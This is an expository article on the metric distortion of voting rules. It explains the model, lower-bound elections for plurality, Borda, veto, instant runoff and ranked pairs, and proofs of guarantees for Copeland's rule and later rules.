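# Metric distortion of voting rules: worst-case guarantees, and whether they are too pessimistic to interpret

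## What the model assumes and what distortion measures

Metric distortion is a concept from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It measures how much worse a voting rule's winner can be for the voters as a whole than the best candidate, when the rule uses only ranked ballots. The candidates may be politicians, job applicants, budget plans or restaurants. Choosing the best one is difficult because a ranking shows that a voter prefers a to b, but not by how much.

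*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues of the first fifteen years of this research, starts from the smallest case, in which half of n voters prefer outcome a and half prefer outcome b. The rankings favour neither, so suppose the rule elects a. The voters who prefer a may barely care, with utility of about 1/2 for either outcome, while those who prefer b have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then a has a total utility of about n/4 and b has about 3n/4. The winner has about a third of the loser's total utility, and the rankings don't show this.

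Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues argue in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that people find it hard to construct utilities and burdensome to state them precisely, while most find it much easier to compare and order options. Researchers in this area therefore take rankings as the input and study how much worse the outcome can be because the numerical information is missing.

### Five rules and one set of ballots

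Five voting rules come up again and again in what follows.

- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- Borda gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked lower, on every ballot, and elects the candidate with the most points.
- Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head majority contests.
- Instant runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next surviving choice, and repeats until one candidate is left. Skowron and Elkind (2017), in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, study it under its other name, Single Transferable Vote or STV.
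- Random dictatorship elects the first choice of a voter drawn uniformly at random.

Random dictatorship is a randomised rule, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. In this case, the probability is the candidate's share of first places. A probability distribution over the candidates is called a lottery. The other rules on the list are deterministic, meaning they name one winner for each set of ballots, given some way of breaking ties.

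The rules can disagree badly. Take 100 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 35 | c | b | a |
| 25 | b | c | a |

Plurality elects a, with 40 first-place votes. Instant runoff eliminates b, whose 25 ballots pass to c, and c then beats a by 60 to 40. Copeland's rule elects b, who beats a by 60 to 40 and c by 65 to 35. Borda also elects b, with 125 points against 95 for c and 80 for a. Random dictatorship can elect any of the three.

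The traditional way to settle such a disagreement is to list properties that a good rule should have. One of the oldest is that the rule should elect the Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in turn. Here that is b, so a rule that picks someone else needs a justification. But some elections have no Condorcet winner, and theorems such as Kenneth Arrow's show that no rule can satisfy certain sets of seemingly modest requirements. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that such results show what rules cannot do but are less helpful in deciding which rules are better. Distortion instead assigns each rule a number by which rules can be compared.

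### Voters and candidates as points

The model places the voters and the m candidates in one space and takes the distance d(v,c) between voter v and candidate c as the cost to v if c wins. Political scientists had long used pictures of this kind. In the spatial theory of voting, a voter's views and a candidate's platform are positions on axes such as liberal to conservative, and voters favour whoever stands closest. Spatial models often assume one or two dimensions. Metric distortion drops that restriction and keeps only the requirement that the distances form a metric: they are never negative, they are symmetric, and they obey the triangle inequality, so that no detour is shorter than the direct way. (Two different points may lie at distance zero. Strictly this makes the object a pseudo-metric, and the difference never matters here.)

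A profile is the list of all voters' rankings in an election. A metric is consistent with a profile if every voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest; a voter equally far from two candidates may rank them either way. The social cost of a candidate, SC(c), is the sum of all voters' distances to c, and o denotes the candidate with the lowest social cost. Some sources, such as MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion*, use the average distance instead, which gives the same ratios because the number of voters cancels.

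Adding up distances assumes that one voter's distance is comparable with another's and that a good choice should minimise the total. Boutilier and colleagues make the same two assumptions in their work with utilities, and concede that they do not hold in every setting. The model also assumes that voters rank candidates honestly and without mistakes.

Assuming that voters and candidates lie in a metric space rules out no set of ballots. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, state that every profile is consistent with some metric, and a simple construction shows why. Let the distance from a voter to the candidate ranked kth out of m be 1 + k/m, and let every other distance between two different points be 2. All the distances then lie between 1 and 2, so any two add up to at least 2 and the triangle inequality always holds.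 Placing everyone on a single line, by contrast, rules out many profiles, including the cycles in which a majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c and a third prefers c to a.

The same freedom means that the rankings almost never identify o. Anshelevich and colleagues also state that any candidate can be optimal in some metric consistent with the rankings, unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate.

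Now the definition. Let f be a rule and f(P) its winner on profile P. Then

distortion of f = max over profiles P, max over metrics d consistent with P, of SC(f(P)) / SC(o).

Distortion takes the worst case twice. For fixed ballots, it takes the largest ratio of the winner's social cost (its total distance from the voters) to that of the optimal candidate o, over all metrics consistent with the ballots. This is the distortion on a profile. The distortion of the rule is then the largest such value over all profiles. Papers write "sup", for supremum, because some ratios approach a limit without reaching it. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks the best candidate, and a distortion of 5 means that the winner's social cost is never more than five times the smallest possible. For a randomised rule, the numerator is the expected social cost of the lottery. If o has social cost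 zero, *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) counts the ratio as 1 when the winner's cost is also zero and as infinite otherwise.

*An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) describes the choice of worst-case distances as a game against an adversary. After the rule picks a winner, the adversary sees the result and chooses any distances consistent with the ballots. If the rule is a lottery, the adversary knows each candidate's probability of winning but not who will be drawn.

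### The inequality behind the guarantees

How much damage can the adversary do? Suppose that a fraction α of the voters prefers a to b. Then in every consistent metric

SC(a) ≤ (2/α − 1) · SC(b).

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice, once to limit the cost of a and once to show that b cannot be too cheap.

Start with the cost of a. A voter who prefers a to b is at least as close to a, so d(v,a) ≤ d(v,b). Any other voter can reach a by way of b, so the triangle inequality gives d(v,a) ≤ d(v,b) + d(a,b). There are (1 − α)n voters of this other sort, and summing over everyone gives

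SC(a) ≤ SC(b) + (1 − α) · n · d(a,b).

Next, the cost of b. Take a voter v who prefers a to b. The way from a to b through v is at least as long as the direct one, so d(a,b) ≤ d(v,a) + d(v,b). Since d(v,a) ≤ d(v,b), the right-hand side is at most 2 · d(v,b). Each of these αn voters is therefore at least half of d(a,b) away from b, and

SC(b) ≥ α · n · d(a,b) / 2, which rearranges to n · d(a,b) ≤ (2/α) · SC(b).

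Putting this into the bound on SC(a) gives SC(a) ≤ SC(b) + (1 − α)(2/α) · SC(b), which is (2/α − 1) · SC(b).

The factor is 3 when α is 1/2, 5/3 when α is 3/4, and 19 when α is 1/10. A Condorcet winner has a majority against every rival, including o, so its total distance from the voters is at most three times the optimum. Anshelevich and colleagues state the inequality in terms of head counts, and Kempe extends it to chains, in which some voters prefer a first candidate to a second, others prefer the second to a third, and so on.

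With only two candidates the bound is exact, because the adversary can put the supporters of a halfway between the two and everybody else at b. In the three-candidate example of 100 ballots above, Copeland's rule and Borda elect b, whom 60 voters prefer to a and 65 to c, so the inequality caps the distortion at 2/0.6 − 1, or 7/3. The adversary reaches this cap by putting b and c at the same spot, two units from a, with the 40 voters who like a best at a and the other 60 halfway across. The 60 are equally far from all three candidates, so any ranking they submit is consistent with these positions. The social cost of a is 60, that of b is 60 + 80 = 140, and the ratio is 7/3. Plurality elects a, whom only 40 voters prefer to either rival, so it has a higher cap, 4. The adversary reaches it by putting the 60 where b and c are and the 40 halfway.

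Only 35 voters prefer c, the instant-runoff winner, to b, so the inequality allows a ratio of about 4.7. No metric consistent with the ballots reaches that ratio. The 65 voters who prefer b to c would all have to be located exactly at b. Forty of them rank a above b, so a would have to be at b too. But the other 25 rank c above a, which is impossible if they are at the same point as a and c is farther away. The inequality compares only two candidates at a time, and the rest of the ballots can rule out the metrics that would reach its bound. Finding the exact distortion on a profile therefore requires considering all the distances together.

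### What the triangle inequality adds

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, before the metric version existed. In their model voters have utilities, and distortion is the ratio of the highest total utility of any candidate to the total utility of the winner. With no limits on the utilities, this ratio is unbounded. If a deterministic rule elects a and at least one voter prefers b, that voter might have a utility of a million for b while every other utility is close to zero. According to Boutilier and colleagues, Procaccia and Rosenschein avoided this problem by assuming that each voter's utilities equal the Borda scores, a very strong restriction.

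A milder remedy is to normalise each voter's utilities to sum to 1, which Boutilier and colleagues justify as giving every voter the same pool of points to distribute. This makes the distortion finite, but it can still be large. With n voters and m candidates, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters gives the winner at least 1/m, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report in their survey that no deterministic rule improves on the order of m².

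Copeland's rule and Borda have better reputations but do worse still. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) records that their distortion is unbounded in this setting. This can happen because both rules can elect a compromise candidate who is nobody's first choice, and if every voter's whole point goes to their first choice, the compromise has a total of zero. Boutilier and colleagues prove that randomised rules cannot get below the order of √m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that distortion still grows with m when each voter's utilities are instead scaled to span the range from 0 to 1.

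Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl replaced utilities with metric costs in 2015, and several of these numbers became constants. They proved that the distortion of Copeland's rule is at most 5 however many candidates run, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3.

The reason is visible in the proof above. In the utility version, a's supporters can be indifferent between a and b while b's supporters care enormously, because nothing connects the two groups. In the metric version, no voter's costs for a and b can differ by more than d(a,b), which limits how strongly anyone can feel about the choice. A voter who prefers a, even slightly, is at least half of d(a,b) from b and adds at least that much to b's social cost. So voters on one side can feel strongly only if the two candidates are far apart, and in that case nearly indifferent voters on the other side add a lot to both candidates'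 social costs.

Cai and colleagues admit that the metric assumption "may still feel like a curious choice". They argue that nobody has to believe in any particular metric, because a low-distortion rule does well under every metric consistent with the voters' rankings.

### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

Distortion takes the worst case over profiles and over the metrics consistent with them, and a distortion figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these steps was taken. To prove that a rule's distortion is at least some number, it is enough to give one profile and one consistent metric that makes the rule's winner look poor. Proving the same for every rule takes one profile and a separate metric for each winner a rule might choose. A proof that a rule's distortion is at most some number must cover all profiles and all consistent metrics.

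Other proofs keep the worst case but use milder assumptions. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, consider only metrics with decisive voters, whose distance to their first choice is at most a set fraction of their distance to their second. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) do the same in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, still take the worst case over all positions of voters and candidates, but they assume noisy ballots, in which a voter is more likely, but not certain, to rank the nearer of two candidates higher.

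Exact computation fixes the profile and lets the adversary choose only the metric. Frank and Lederer draw profiles from random models or take them from PrefLib, a library of real preference data. For each profile, they find the worst consistent metric by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They average over profiles, but the distances for each profile are still the worst its ballots allow.

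## Elections in which every rule, or a familiar rule, does badly

A single bad election, with one consistent metric, gives a lower bound on a rule's distortion. Finding a worse election can only raise this bound. Two candidates are enough to give a lower bound that holds for every deterministic rule.

### Two candidates and an even split

Let 50 voters prefer a and 50 prefer b. A deterministic rule has to elect one of them, so suppose it elects a. Put the 50 supporters of a midway between the candidates, at distance 1 from each. Put the 50 supporters of b exactly where b is, at distance 0 from b and 2 from a. Then

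SC(a) = 50 · 1 + 50 · 2 = 150, and SC(b) = 50 · 1 + 50 · 0 = 50.

The ratio is 3. If the rule elects b instead, the mirror image of this arrangement also gives 3. Anshelevich and colleagues used this example to prove that no deterministic rule has distortion below 3, even if voters and candidates all lie on a single line.

The example also works without an exact tie. Skowron and Elkind use a version in which the midway group has one more voter than the other. With 51 voters midway and 50 on b, candidate a wins a majority, but its total distance from the voters is 151, against 51 for b, a ratio of 2.96. Electing the minority candidate b would not help, because the same votes could come from 51 voters on a and 50 midway, which would give b a total distance of 152, against 50 for a.

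Without the metric assumption, the ratio in this election would be unbounded. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) shows this for the smallest version, with one voter on each side.

A majority cycle leads to the same worst-case ratio as a tie. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2017) gives an example with three voters whose rankings are abc, bca and cab. Suppose a wins. The first voter may be at distance 1 from all three candidates, the second at distance 1 from b and c but 3 from a, and the third at distance 0 from c and 2 from the others. The distances then add up to 6 for a and 2 for c, a ratio of 3. The rankings are symmetric among the candidates, so the ratio can be 3 whoever wins.

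A randomised rule can hedge by giving both candidates a chance of winning. In the two-candidate election, some candidate wins with probability p of at least 1/2. The adversary chooses distances that make this candidate three times as costly as the other, so the expected cost is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p times the optimum, which is at least 2. Anshelevich and Postl derived the lower bound of 2 this way, and a fair coin achieves exactly 2 on this profile. For some years researchers conjectured that 2 was the best possible guarantee over all profiles, until more elaborate elections raised the lower bound to 2.11264.

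### Plurality and Borda

No deterministic rule that sees only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. Some familiar rules have a much higher worst-case distortion, and elections as simple as the one above are enough to show it.

The worst case for plurality is vote splitting. Take five candidates, b and a1 to a4, and put the four a's at the same point, two units from b. Of 100 voters, 80 are at that point and 20 are midway. The 20 in the middle vote for b. The 80 are at distance zero from all four a's, so they may rank these four in any order, and 20 of them put each one first. All five candidates now have 20 first places. If the tie goes to b, then

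SC(b) = 20 · 1 + 80 · 2 = 180, and SC(a1) = 20 · 1 = 20,

and the ratio is 9. One more voter in the middle makes b the outright winner, and the ratio is then 181/21, or about 8.6. With ten times as many voters and one extra it is 8.96.

With m candidates, the same arrangement has m − 1 rivals at one point and 1/m of the voters in the middle, and the ratio is 2m − 1. A plurality winner is ranked first by at least 1/m of the voters, so at least that fraction prefers the winner to o. Setting α = 1/m in the previous section's inequality, which has the factor 2/α − 1, then gives an upper bound of 2m − 1. Anshelevich and colleagues proved both the lower and upper bounds.

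Borda has the same worst case, 2m − 1, for nearly the opposite reason. The 100 voters stay where they are, but the candidates trade places, so that a is alone at the popular point and b1 to b4 are together on the far side. Every voter ranks the b's in the order b1, b2, b3, b4. The 80 voters at a rank a first, and the 20 in the middle rank a last. Then a has 80 · 4 = 320 points and b1 has 80 · 3 + 20 · 4 = 320. If b1 wins this tie, the winner's cost is again 180, compared with 20 for a.

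So Borda can elect b1 although 80 per cent of the voters rank a first. This happens because of b2, b3 and b4, which have no prospect of winning. Without them, a beats b1 by 80 points to 20. Each of them is ranked below b1 on all 100 ballots but below a on only 80, so each adds 100 points to b1's score and 80 to a's. Three of them close the 60-point gap. Goyal and Sarmasarkar attribute the linear growth of Borda's distortion to this sensitivity to irrelevant candidates, and find the effect much weaker when voters rank with some noise.

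The upper bound follows from comparing the Borda scores of the winner and o. Each voter who prefers the winner to o gives the winner at most m − 1 more points than o, and every other voter gives o at least one more point than the winner. The winner's total is at least o's, so if s of the n voters prefer the winner, then s(m − 1) ≥ n − s. This means s is at least n/m, the same bound as for plurality.

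Plurality and Borda each do well in the other's bad election. In Borda's bad election, plurality elects a by 80 first places to 20. In plurality's bad election, if the voters who don't put a1 first put a1 second, Borda elects a1 with 320 points, while b gets 80.

### Approval-type rules and scoring rules in general

Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their k highest-ranked candidates, where k is at least 2 and less than m. Veto is the case k = m − 1, and it elects the candidate with the fewest last places. The distortion of these rules grows with the number of voters n, up to 2n − 1, and does not depend on the number of candidates m.

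With three candidates, 2-approval and veto are the same rule. Let 99 voters rank a first, b second and c third, and let one voter rank b, c, a. Candidate b has 100 points and a has 99, so b wins. If the 99 are exactly at a, and the last voter is midway between a and the point that b and c share, b costs 1 + 99 · 2 = 199 and a costs 1. The single dissenter is nearly indifferent and decides the election, because the ballots of the other 99 give a and b the same score. The ratio can't go higher, since the inequality with α = 1/n gives 2n − 1 whenever even one voter prefers the winner to o. (Ties need some care. If all voters rank a, b, c, then a and b tie under veto, and a tie-break in favour of b makes the distortion infinite.)

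All four rules are scoring rules, which fix a number of points for each position on the ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. Skowron and Elkind prove that no set of points is good enough. Their proof uses one family of elections on a line. In each election, z of the m candidates are at a popular point and the other m − z are two units away. Some voters are at the popular point, and the rest are midway between the two groups of candidates. Plurality's bad election is the case z = m − 1, and Borda's is z = 1.

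For any scoring rule, some z works. Scale the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, z = 1 works, as it did for veto. Otherwise, with many positions between 1 and 0, the points must fall slowly somewhere, so for some z the average value of the first z places is only slightly higher than the value of place z + 1. The voters at the popular point then give its z candidates this average and the best outsider almost as much, so a small group in the middle can make the outsider win.

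The resulting lower bound for every scoring rule is 1 + 2√(ln m − 1). It grows without limit as m increases, but very slowly, reaching about 3.3 for ten candidates and 4.8 for a hundred. This is far below the distortion of plurality and Borda, which is 19 for ten candidates and 199 for a hundred. Skowron and Elkind also show that the harmonic rule, which gives 1/j points for place j, has distortion at most of order m/√(ln m), so scoring rules differ in their distortion. The harmonic rule's lower bound, of order m/ln m, is still close to linear.

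### Instant runoff

Instant runoff undoes some of the vote splitting. In plurality's bad election, once one of the a's drops out, that candidate's 20 voters move to another a, and b can't win. Skowron and Elkind prove that instant runoff's distortion is at most of order log m, and for some elections is at least of order √(log m).

The upper bound holds because votes can drift only slowly away from the best candidate, o. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) give a short version of the proof in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*. Suppose that more than half of the voters are within a small distance r of o. When k candidates are left, the one with the fewest votes has at most 1/k of them, so at most that share of the voters moves. By the triangle inequality, a voter near o who moves ends up with a candidate at most 2r farther from o than the last one. The average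 drift over all rounds is therefore at most about 4r(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m), and this sum grows like log m. A candidate farther from o than that never attracts the majority around o and can't win. So if the winner is far from o, at least half of the voters must be at distance r or more from o, which means that o's total distance to the voters is also large.

This proof guarantees that instant runoff's distortion is at most 8(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) + 5. With five candidates, that bound is about 23, while plurality's exact worst case is 9. The bound is lower than plurality's worst case, 2m − 1, only with 17 or more candidates. The proof is loose for small elections, so this comparison doesn't show that instant runoff is worse than plurality there. The order of growth is also a poor guide to an election with five candidates.

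The lower bound has the same limitation. Skowron and Elkind place the candidates at the nodes of a tree and add one more candidate, the hub, at a point joined to every leaf. The distance between two points is the number of steps on the shortest path. Many voters are at leaves, one step from the hub, but none is at the hub itself, so the hub gets no first-place votes and is eliminated first. The leaf candidates, with one vote each, are eliminated next, and their votes move up to the next layer. Elimination continues layer by layer until the root wins, with every tie broken in its favor, although most voters are as far from the root as the tree allows.

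With four layers, the tree has 596 candidates and 684 voters. The root's social cost is 1,656 and the hub's is 1,080, a ratio of only 1.5. Five layers need more than 22,000 candidates and give a ratio of 2. Two candidates are enough to force a ratio of 3 on every deterministic rule, but the tree first exceeds 3 at eight layers, with tens of billions of candidates. Instant runoff may well do worse in other elections of realistic size. The tree proves that no constant bounds the rule's distortion, but this result concerns very large m.

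The tree also requires an unusual space, in which hundreds of candidates are all two steps from one another. Anagnostides and colleagues bound the distortion of instant runoff in spaces with few dimensions. They use the doubling dimension, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball. In ordinary space it is proportional to the number of dimensions. If the doubling dimension is d, the distortion is at most of order d · log log m, and they conjecture that the log log m is unnecessary. On a line they prove a bound of 15 for any number of candidates, without trying to find the best constant. They also adapt the tree to show that the distortion can be as high as order √d.

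Dimension matters because it affects how widely votes can scatter. On a line, when the last candidate near o is eliminated, the voters around o can move only to the nearest surviving candidate on the left or the nearest on the right. Their votes stay together in large blocks, so the candidates who receive them are hard to eliminate. In a high-dimensional space, the same voters could scatter over many candidates, who are then eliminated one at a time.

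This assumption does not improve the worst-case guarantees of plurality, Borda, k-approval or veto, because their worst elections already fit on a line. Someone who thinks politics has one or two main dimensions can discount the tree as evidence against instant runoff, but the vote-splitting example still counts against plurality.

### Ranked pairs and Schulze

The next two rules use the sizes of the head-to-head majorities. Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and locks each one in unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked. The winner is the candidate with no locked-in defeat. Schulze's rule compares chains of victories, in which each candidate beats the next. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority, and the winner's strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

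Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that ranked pairs has distortion 3, the best possible. They had proved it for elections whose majority cycles contain at most four candidates. Goel and colleagues disproved the conjecture with an election that has a cycle of five. Here it is with 100 voters and candidates x1 to x5:

| Voters | Ranking | Distances, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | x4, x5, x2, x3, x1 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 |
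| 33 | x5, x3, x4, x1, x2 | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| 34 | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Candidate x1 beats x2 by 67 to 33, x2 beats x3 by the same margin, and so on down to x5. In every other pair, the later candidate wins by 66 to 34, so x5 beats x1. Ranked pairs locks in the four 67-vote results first. Each 66-vote result would then complete a cycle, so x1 wins. Schulze's rule also elects x1, because the chain from x1 to x5 has strength 67 and the chain back has strength 66. The social cost of x1 is 365 and that of x5 is 101, a ratio of 3.6. In longer versions of this election, the ratio approaches 5, which is the known guarantee for Copeland's rule.

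At the time, it seemed possible that 5 was the true value for all three rules. Kempe showed that the distortion of ranked pairs and Schulze grows with the number of candidates, m. It lies between about 0.71√m and, up to lower-order terms, 2.83√m. The 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues gives the same order of growth for ranked pairs. So the figure of 5 from Goel and colleagues is still a valid lower bound for these two rules, but it is far below their distortion when there are many candidates.

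Kempe's bad election extends the five-candidate one. In the version with 50 candidates and 12 voters, two voters rank the candidates x1, x2, ..., x50. Each of the other ten divides this list into blocks of ten, with shorter blocks at the ends, and reverses the order of the blocks but not the order inside them. These ten voters all cut the list at different places, so only one voter reverses any given pair of neighbours. Each candidate therefore beats the next by 11 votes to 1, and x1 wins under both rules, although ten of the twelve voters prefer x50 to x1. Kempe's distances put those ten at distance 1 from x50 and at distance 9 or 11 from x1, and the other two at distance 5 from every candidate. The total distance is 118 for x1 and 20 for x50, a ratio of 5.9.

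The proof of the upper bound has two cases, depending on how many voters prefer the winner w to o. If at least a fraction 1/√(2m) do, the inequality for two candidates gives a factor of about 2.83√m. If fewer do, almost everyone prefers o, and the rule can elect w only if a chain of victories leads from w to o, each at least as lopsided as o's victory over w. Over a stretch of about √(m/2) links, at most half of the voters disagree with any of the victories, so at least half prefer the candidate at the start of the stretch to the one at the end. About √(2m) such stretches lead from w to o, and Kempe's inequality for chains again gives about 2.83√m.

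### What the bad elections have in common

Most of these elections are decided by close results. Plurality's winner has 21 votes against 20, Borda's wins by a tie-break or one extra voter, veto's leads by 100 to 99, and ranked pairs ranks majorities of 67 above majorities of 66. A close score doesn't always mean that the voters are divided, however. In the two-candidate election they are split, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. In Borda's bad election, 80 voters rank candidate a first, and the inequality shows that a's total distance from the voters is at most 1.5 times the optimum. The corresponding figure in veto's bad election is 1.02. In both of these elections the ballots clearly point to a good candidate, but the rule's scoring fails to elect it. This is a better reason to criticise a rule than its worst ratio alone, because it compares the rule with what another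 rule could do with the same ballots.

In these elections, the winner's supporters are usually almost indifferent between the winner and the optimal candidate. Anshelevich and Postl note that many of their worst cases have a large number of voters who are indifferent between their first choice and the optimal candidate. Voters on the other side tend to be located exactly at their favourite candidate's position. Neither group plausibly describes a whole electorate, but ranked ballots cannot rule out either one.

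Rivals also come in clusters, like the four a's in the plurality election and the four b's in the Borda election. Clusters are easier to imagine in practice, since parties put up several similar candidates. A rule that rewards or punishes parties for doing so invites manipulation through nominations.

The ratio is also large when voters are located exactly at a candidate's position, because the optimal cost in the denominator is then very small. Suppose that every voter in plurality's election is one unit farther from every candidate, as if the voters all cared about something that none of the five candidates offers. The ballots are still consistent with the distances, and electing b instead of a1 still adds 160 to the total distance. But the costs are now 280 and 120, so the ratio is 2.3 instead of 9. In veto's election, the same change reduces the ratio from 199 to about 3.

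## Deterministic rules and the proofs of their guarantees

A guarantee must hold in every election, and its proof can use only the rankings and the triangle inequality, because ballots don't reveal anyone's position. Between 2015 and 2020, proofs of this kind lowered the best guarantee for a deterministic rule from 5 to 3. No deterministic rule can have a lower guarantee, because an even split between two candidates forces a ratio of 3.

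### Copeland's rule and majority steps

Copeland's rule elects the candidate a with the most head-to-head wins. Suppose that no contest ends in a tie. If a beats o, the inequality for two candidates caps the ratio at 3. If o beats a, then a must beat some third candidate c who beats o. Otherwise o would beat a and everyone a beats, and so have more wins than a. So a is at most two majority victories away from o. The uncovered set consists of the candidates who have this property against every rival.

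Applying the two-candidate inequality twice would give SC(a) ≤ 3 · SC(c) ≤ 9 · SC(o). This is weaker than the bound of 5 that Anshelevich and colleagues proved. One way to get the 5 is to pair up voters. Let G be a group of exactly half the voters who all prefer a to c, and let H be a group of exactly half the voters who all prefer c to o. (If n is odd, count every ballot twice.)

Start with the cost of a. Pair each voter u outside G with a different voter v inside it. One way from u to a leads through o and then v, so

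d(u,a) ≤ d(u,o) + d(v,o) + d(v,a) ≤ d(u,o) + d(v,o) + d(v,c).

The last step holds because v prefers a to c. For the same reason, v's own distance to a is at most d(v,c). Adding up all the pairs counts each voter's distance to o once and each G member's distance to c twice:

SC(a) ≤ SC(o) + 2T, where T is the sum of d(v,c) over the voters in G.

Next, bound T. A voter who belongs to both G and H is at least as close to c as to o, so d(v,c) ≤ d(v,o). Pair each remaining voter v in G with a different voter w who is in H but not in G. There are enough partners because G and H have the same size. Going from v to c by way of o and w gives

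d(v,c) ≤ d(v,o) + d(w,o) + d(w,c) ≤ d(v,o) + 2 · d(w,o).

No voter's distance to o now appears more than twice, so T ≤ 2 · SC(o), and therefore SC(a) ≤ 5 · SC(o).

If it takes more than two victories to get from a to o, the pairing in the last step can be repeated. Each additional victory adds at most SC(o) to T, and so 2 · SC(o) to the bound on a. The result is

SC(a) ≤ (1 + 2 × number of majority steps from a to o) · SC(o),

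which is 3 for one step, 5 for two and 7 for three. It is a special case of Kempe's inequality for chains.

The 5 is exact. Put a, o and c on a line at positions 0, 2 and 4, with 50 voters at o and 50 voters at position 3, midway between o and c. The voters at o are equally far from a and c, so they may rank o, a, c. The others are equally far from o and c, so they may rank c, o, a. Then a ties with c, c ties with o, and the social costs are

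SC(a) = 50 · 2 + 50 · 3 = 250, and SC(o) = 50 · 0 + 50 · 1 = 50.

The example doesn't depend on ties. Adding one voter at distance 2 from all three candidates, who ranks them a, c, o, turns both ties into victories by 51 to 50. We then replace c with three candidates at the same point, whom the voters rank in a majority cycle. Candidate a beats all three and wins outright, since each of the three has two victories and o has one. The ratio is 252/52, or about 4.85, and it approaches 5 as the number of voters grows. Copeland's rule elects a, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer o, because it counts victories without regard to their size.

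Copeland's rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and a Condorcet winner's distortion is at most 3. The rule's distortion can therefore exceed 3 only in elections with a majority cycle or a tied pairwise contest.

### Taking the size of the victories into account

The best guarantee remained 5 for four years. Goel and colleagues conjectured that no rule using only head-to-head counts could improve on it. Munagala and Wang (2019) disproved this in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* with a rule whose distortion is 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

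Their starting point is that the bound of 5 is tight only when both victories on the way from a to o are as narrow as possible. They therefore demand more voters for one of the two steps and accept fewer for the other. A candidate a passes their test if, for every rival b, one of the following holds:

- at least 38.2 per cent of voters prefer a to b;
- there is a third candidate c such that at least 38.2 per cent prefer a to c and at least 61.8 per cent prefer c to b.

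The candidates who pass form the weighted uncovered set, and the rule elects any one of them. In the bad election for Copeland's rule, a fails the test against o because only one of the 101 voters prefers a to o, and only 51 prefer c to o, which is too few for the second condition.

The percentages come from balancing two bounds. Let λ be the larger share and 1 − λ the smaller. If a share 1 − λ of the voters prefers a to o directly, the two-candidate inequality gives a factor of 2/(1 − λ) − 1. If a is connected to o only through a third candidate, the factor is at most the larger of this number and 1 + 2/λ. Raising λ lowers 1 + 2/λ but increases the other bound, so the guarantee is best when the two are equal. This happens when λ² + λ = 1, so λ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and both bounds equal 2 + √5.

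The rule works only if every election has a candidate who passes. Munagala and Wang prove this by contradiction. Suppose every candidate fails against some rival. Moving repeatedly from a candidate to a rival they fail against must eventually return to an earlier candidate, so there is a cycle x1, x2, ..., xk in which each fails against the next, and xk fails against x1. Fewer than 38.2 per cent of voters prefer x1 to x2, because x1 fails against x2. More than 61.8 per cent prefer x1 to xk, because fewer than 38.2 per cent prefer xk to x1. So among x2, ..., xk there must be two consecutive candidates x and y, with y right after x, such that at most 61.8 per cent prefer x1 to x and more than 61.8 per cent prefer x1 to y. At least 38.2 per cent then prefer x to x1, which makes x1 a valid go-between for x against y. This contradicts x failing against y.

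Munagala and Wang also show that no other value of λ gives a lower distortion. Getting from 4.236 to 3 took a different idea.

### Proofs as flows

Kempe turned arguments like the pairing argument for Copeland's rule into a general method. Given the ballots, a winner w and a candidate o, finding the worst consistent metric is a linear program. Its dual is a second linear program in which any feasible solution gives an upper bound on the maximum of the first. One feasible solution of the dual therefore proves an upper bound for every consistent metric.

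Kempe shows that such solutions can take the form of a flow. One unit starts at d(v,w) for each voter v, and all of it must end at distances to o. If v prefers x to y, flow can move from d(v,x) to d(v,y) without adding to the bound, because d(v,x) ≤ d(v,y). Flow can also move from one voter to another, from d(v,x) to d(u,x), but by the triangle inequality each unit moved adds d(v,o) + d(u,o) to the bound. The final bound on SC(w) is the sum of these added terms and the distances to o where the flow ends. If it contains no voter's distance to o more than γ times, then SC(w) ≤ γ · SC(o). The proof of the bound of 5 above is a flow of this kind, and each pairing in it is a move between two voters. Munagala and Wang's bound of 2 + √5 also follows from a single flow.

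The linear program also gives a voting rule, which elects the candidate whose worst ratio on the given ballots is lowest. By construction, no deterministic rule has lower distortion on any profile. But the construction doesn't bound how high that lowest ratio can get across profiles, and a computer can solve the program for only one profile at a time.

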